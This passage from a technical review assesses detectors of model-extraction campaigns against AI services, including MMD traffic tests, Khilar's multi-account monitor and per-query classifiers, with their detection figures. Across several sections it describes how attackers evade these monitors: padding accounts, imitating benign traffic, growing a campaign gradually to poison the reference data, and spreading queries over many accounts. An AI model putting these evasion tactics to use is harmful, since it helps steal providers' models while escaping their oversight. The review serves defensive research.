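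Some of the rivals' figures appear to come from earlier papers. Kariyappa and colleagues had reported the same two clone accuracies for their ensemble, 51.34% on MNIST and 30.15% on flowers. Their undefended clones reached 90.18% and 69.85%, well below the 97.23% and 82.35% in the table, so the columns don't share a baseline. The table also gives Adaptive Misinformation's results to one decimal place, not two, and on CIFAR-100 the clone made against that defence is more accurate than the undefended one. Mei and colleagues do not say which defences they ran themselves. Such differences cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10 between 12.42% and the next best result, 68.50%, but smaller gaps between the rivals mean little.

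D-ADD lowers the target model's accuracy for customers slightly more than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the worst loss as below 0.1%, but the paper's table shows drops of 0.28 percentage points on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-100.

### Comparing new traffic with past traffic

D-ADD needs a fixed list of classes, which a chatbot doesn't have. Liu, Guo and Dong instead compare a batch of prompts with the provider's past benign traffic, using a standard statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They turn each prompt into an embedding and measure the similarity k(x, y) of two embeddings with a function that is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For m past prompts x and n new prompts y,

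MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ_(i,j) k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

This is the average similarity among past prompts, plus the average among new prompts, minus twice the average between the two sets. If all three averages are 0.60, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If the average among new prompts is instead 0.70 and the average between the two sets is 0.58, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.16 = 0.14.

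To set the threshold, Liu, Guo and Dong compare 1,000 pairs of benign batches and take the 95th percentile. They then score each new batch by its average MMD² against 20 benign batches. The false positive rate was 0.3% rather than the expected 5%, because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With one reference batch instead of 20, the rate was 5.3%.

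They tested the detector on fourteen combinations of attack and benign queries. Attackers sent, for example, medical questions, Wikipedia text or templated reading-comprehension prompts, while benign customers sent film reviews, news or ordinary questions. With batches of 1,500 queries, the results were:

| Attack share of the batch | Attack batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
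| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

The drop is steep at low shares because, for large batches, a mixture containing a share ρ of attack queries has an MMD² of ρ² times the value for pure attack traffic. At a 5% share, this is 1/400 of the pure-attack value. Longer batches help because they reduce random variation in the statistic. In a test on five of the combinations, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100 queries to 74.4% with 1,500.

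Detection rates also varied widely around the 59.0% average. At the same 5% share, the detector caught every batch when attackers wrapped their prompts in templates. It caught 4% of batches in two tests where attackers sent Wikipedia text and customers sent reading-comprehension questions on similar subjects.

An attacker can also choose queries that look more like benign traffic. On a film-review classifier, this reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the clone's accuracy from 76.38% to 67.43%. Every version tested was still caught every time at shares of 10% or more.

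### What happens when past traffic changes

MMD needs no attack examples, but it assumes that past traffic is free of attacks and still represents what customers send. Undiscovered attacks in that traffic cause false alarms and can hide later attacks. In experiments by Liu, Guo and Dong, when attack queries made up 10% of the reference traffic, the detector flagged 93.9% of benign batches and none of the batches with a 10% attack share, which matched the reference better than clean traffic did. Even 1% contamination of the reference traffic reduced detection of batches with a 5% attack share from 59.7% to 31.0%.

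Benign traffic also changes over time. Liu, Guo and Dong drew the reference and test batches for each combination from one collection of benign queries, so their false positive rate doesn't reflect such changes. Khilar ran the MMD test on successive weeks of real ChatGPT conversations, with the threshold set on earlier weeks to give a 1% false alarm rate. On later weeks, its false alarm rate was 11.6%, and it caught 60% of campaigns that sent generated mathematics problems. With a threshold chosen afterwards to give 1% false alarms, it would still have caught 58%, so the score remained informative even though the earlier threshold no longer suited the traffic.

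### Templates and ordinary prompts

In an October 2026 benchmark, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three group-level detectors on batches of 50 queries. The attacks were QEDKS, which uses templated prompts, and SeqKD, which copies prompts from the benchmark's shared pool. SEAT, one of the detectors in the table, checks each batch for an unusual share of similar pairs.

| Detector | QEDKS batches flagged | SeqKD batches flagged | Benign batches flagged |
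|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

There were very few batches, but the contrast makes sense because QEDKS's prompts have much in common, while SeqKD's are mostly real chat prompts.

The batches may also have been too small to reveal SeqKD. About 20% of its pool is test questions. If the other 80% matches benign traffic, the MMD² is 4% (0.2²) of what the test questions alone would produce. In the separate tests with 1,500-query batches, MMD detected every batch with a 25% attack share, so it might also detect SeqKD if the provider waited for more queries. An attacker could avoid this by leaving out the test questions.

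### Attacks spread over many accounts

In Khilar's simulated campaigns, each of the attacker's 50 accounts sent about as much as an ordinary user. Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

Khilar's own monitor looks for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same way. It works in four steps:

1. It summarises the topics of each account's queries as a vector and subtracts what the previous four weeks of traffic would predict. The result, y_a, describes how account a deviates from normal.
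2. It compares the deviations of every pair of accounts and uses the strongest pattern in these comparisons (the leading eigenvector of the matrix) to select a group.
3. It scores the group by how concentrated its queries are on a broad topic, relative to how many are near-duplicates.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds nearly all the scores from past weeks.

An attacker can weaken the signal by padding every account with ordinary prompts, which makes each deviation smaller. Khilar's remedy is to compare only the directions of the deviations. After removing the average deviation of all accounts that week, the monitor gives each pair of accounts the similarity

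R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖),

and sets the similarity of an account with itself to zero. If padding halves y_a without changing its direction, R_ab stays the same.

Khilar developed the monitor on 24 test weeks, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later ones. The table gives the share of tests on those later weeks in which each version raised an alarm:

| Traffic | Size and direction | Direction only |
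|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Generated mathematics problems | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with half the prompts replaced by ordinary ones | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, with mathematics over-represented | 0% | 4% |
| Randomly chosen prompts from real users | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless mathematics test run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Harmless mathematics test run from three accounts | 88% | 34% |

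The last two rows confirm that the monitor detects a shift in topic, whatever the group's purpose. Further tests contradicted Khilar's expectation that it would recognise generated training data by its lack of near-duplicates. In the development weeks, the monitor caught 94% of campaigns that used problems written by people and 79% of those that used generated problems. It caught only 1% of campaigns that used a generated dataset on a broad range of topics.

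### The limit set by similar customers

Khilar describes benign coordination as the underlying limit on detection. Students with the same homework and companies with automated scripts also produce groups of queries on unusual topics, so a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than nearly all of these groups.

Suppose that in a share π of attack-free weeks, some benign group behaves exactly as the attacker's accounts would. A monitor that catches the attack with probability T also raises an alarm for this group with probability T. Its false alarm rate α is therefore at least πT, which gives

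T ≤ α/π.

If such a group appears in 5% of weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, no monitor can catch more than 20% of these campaigns. A campaign that relays real customers' requests may come close to this case.

An attacker without customers to imitate has to accept some loss. Khilar proves that the hardest campaign to detect uses real users' prompts and only increases the proportion that are useful to the attacker. In the ChatGPT data, 1.48% of prompts were about mathematics, so an attacker sending 19,680 queries over twelve weeks would include about 291 of these at the normal rate. It could safely add only about 51 more against an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch.

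Khilar also trained a small model on the data from each campaign and measured its improvement on a school mathematics test. With 3,000 queries, the easily detected campaign improved the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector improved it by 4.4. Evading detection reduces the clone's improvement only when the clone lacks the skill to begin with. Another small model, which already had much of the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts, and replacing half of them with ordinary prompts did not change the gain.

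Instead of using attack data, this approach assumes that the attacker's accounts are more distinctive as a group than any group of customers. That assumption is harder to meet in a large service. The simulated attackers controlled between 14% and 50% of the monitored accounts, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both kept false alarms low and caught campaigns reliably.

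A patient attacker can also corrupt the history that sets the threshold. When the mathematics campaign grew gradually over eight weeks instead of starting at full size, detection by the direction-only version fell from 98% to 32%. Keeping an old, fixed copy of the reference traffic helps somewhat, but the copy becomes outdated as customers' interests change.

The monitor works better when a provider already knows some of the attacker's accounts. In simulations with up to 10,000 accounts, where investigators had identified 30% of the attacker's accounts by other means, searching for accounts with similar deviations recovered 96–100% of them. The search required knowing the size of the campaign and using the accounts' true labels to choose thresholds, so a real investigation would probably recover fewer.

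### When a per-query detector is still worth having

A per-query detector is most useful when some attack queries are highly distinctive. Suppose one query in 2,000 belongs to a campaign, 90% of the campaign's queries contain a fixed instruction, and one benign query in 100,000 contains it by chance. A rule that flags the instruction has a precision of about 98%. A group-level test could easily miss the same campaign because it makes up only 0.05% of traffic. Spreading the queries over thousands of accounts doesn't help the attacker evade the rule.

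The same applies to a specialised image model whose attackers send unrelated photographs. If a retina classifier receives a picture of a kitchen, the defender has little reason to wait for 15 more queries before acting. Customers also have few legitimate reasons to send such pictures, so false alarms should be rare.

Detection speed matters because the attacker keeps every answer given before an alarm. In Khilar's simulations, the monitor typically caught the mathematics campaign in its first week. By then, the small model trained on the answers had gained 8.8 percentage points, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 queries. A per-query detector could have withheld some of those answers if it recognised the prompts.

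Per-query scores can also improve a group-level detector. If the attack and benign distributions are known, the queries are independent and a share ρ of them belong to the attack, the best score for a batch is

Σᵢ log[1 − ρ + ρ · p_a(xᵢ)/p_b(xᵢ)].

A trained classifier estimates the ratio p_a/p_b. Suppose a feature appears in one in 100 attack queries and one in 100,000 benign ones. With ρ at 5%, a query with the feature adds 3.9 to the sum, and a query without it subtracts only 0.0005. One query with the feature therefore outweighs thousands without it, whereas in MMD it would be one of 1,500 embeddings. This advantage depends on knowing the attack, so a provider that expects new attacks should run MMD or a similar test alongside the classifier.

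A per-query detector is not worth the false alarms when attackers send ordinary prompts and customers ask similar questions. Lowering its threshold flags more customers but reveals little about who is copying the model. A provider in this situation would do better to use group-level tests to select accounts for investigation, and payment records, network addresses and other account data to find out who controls them.
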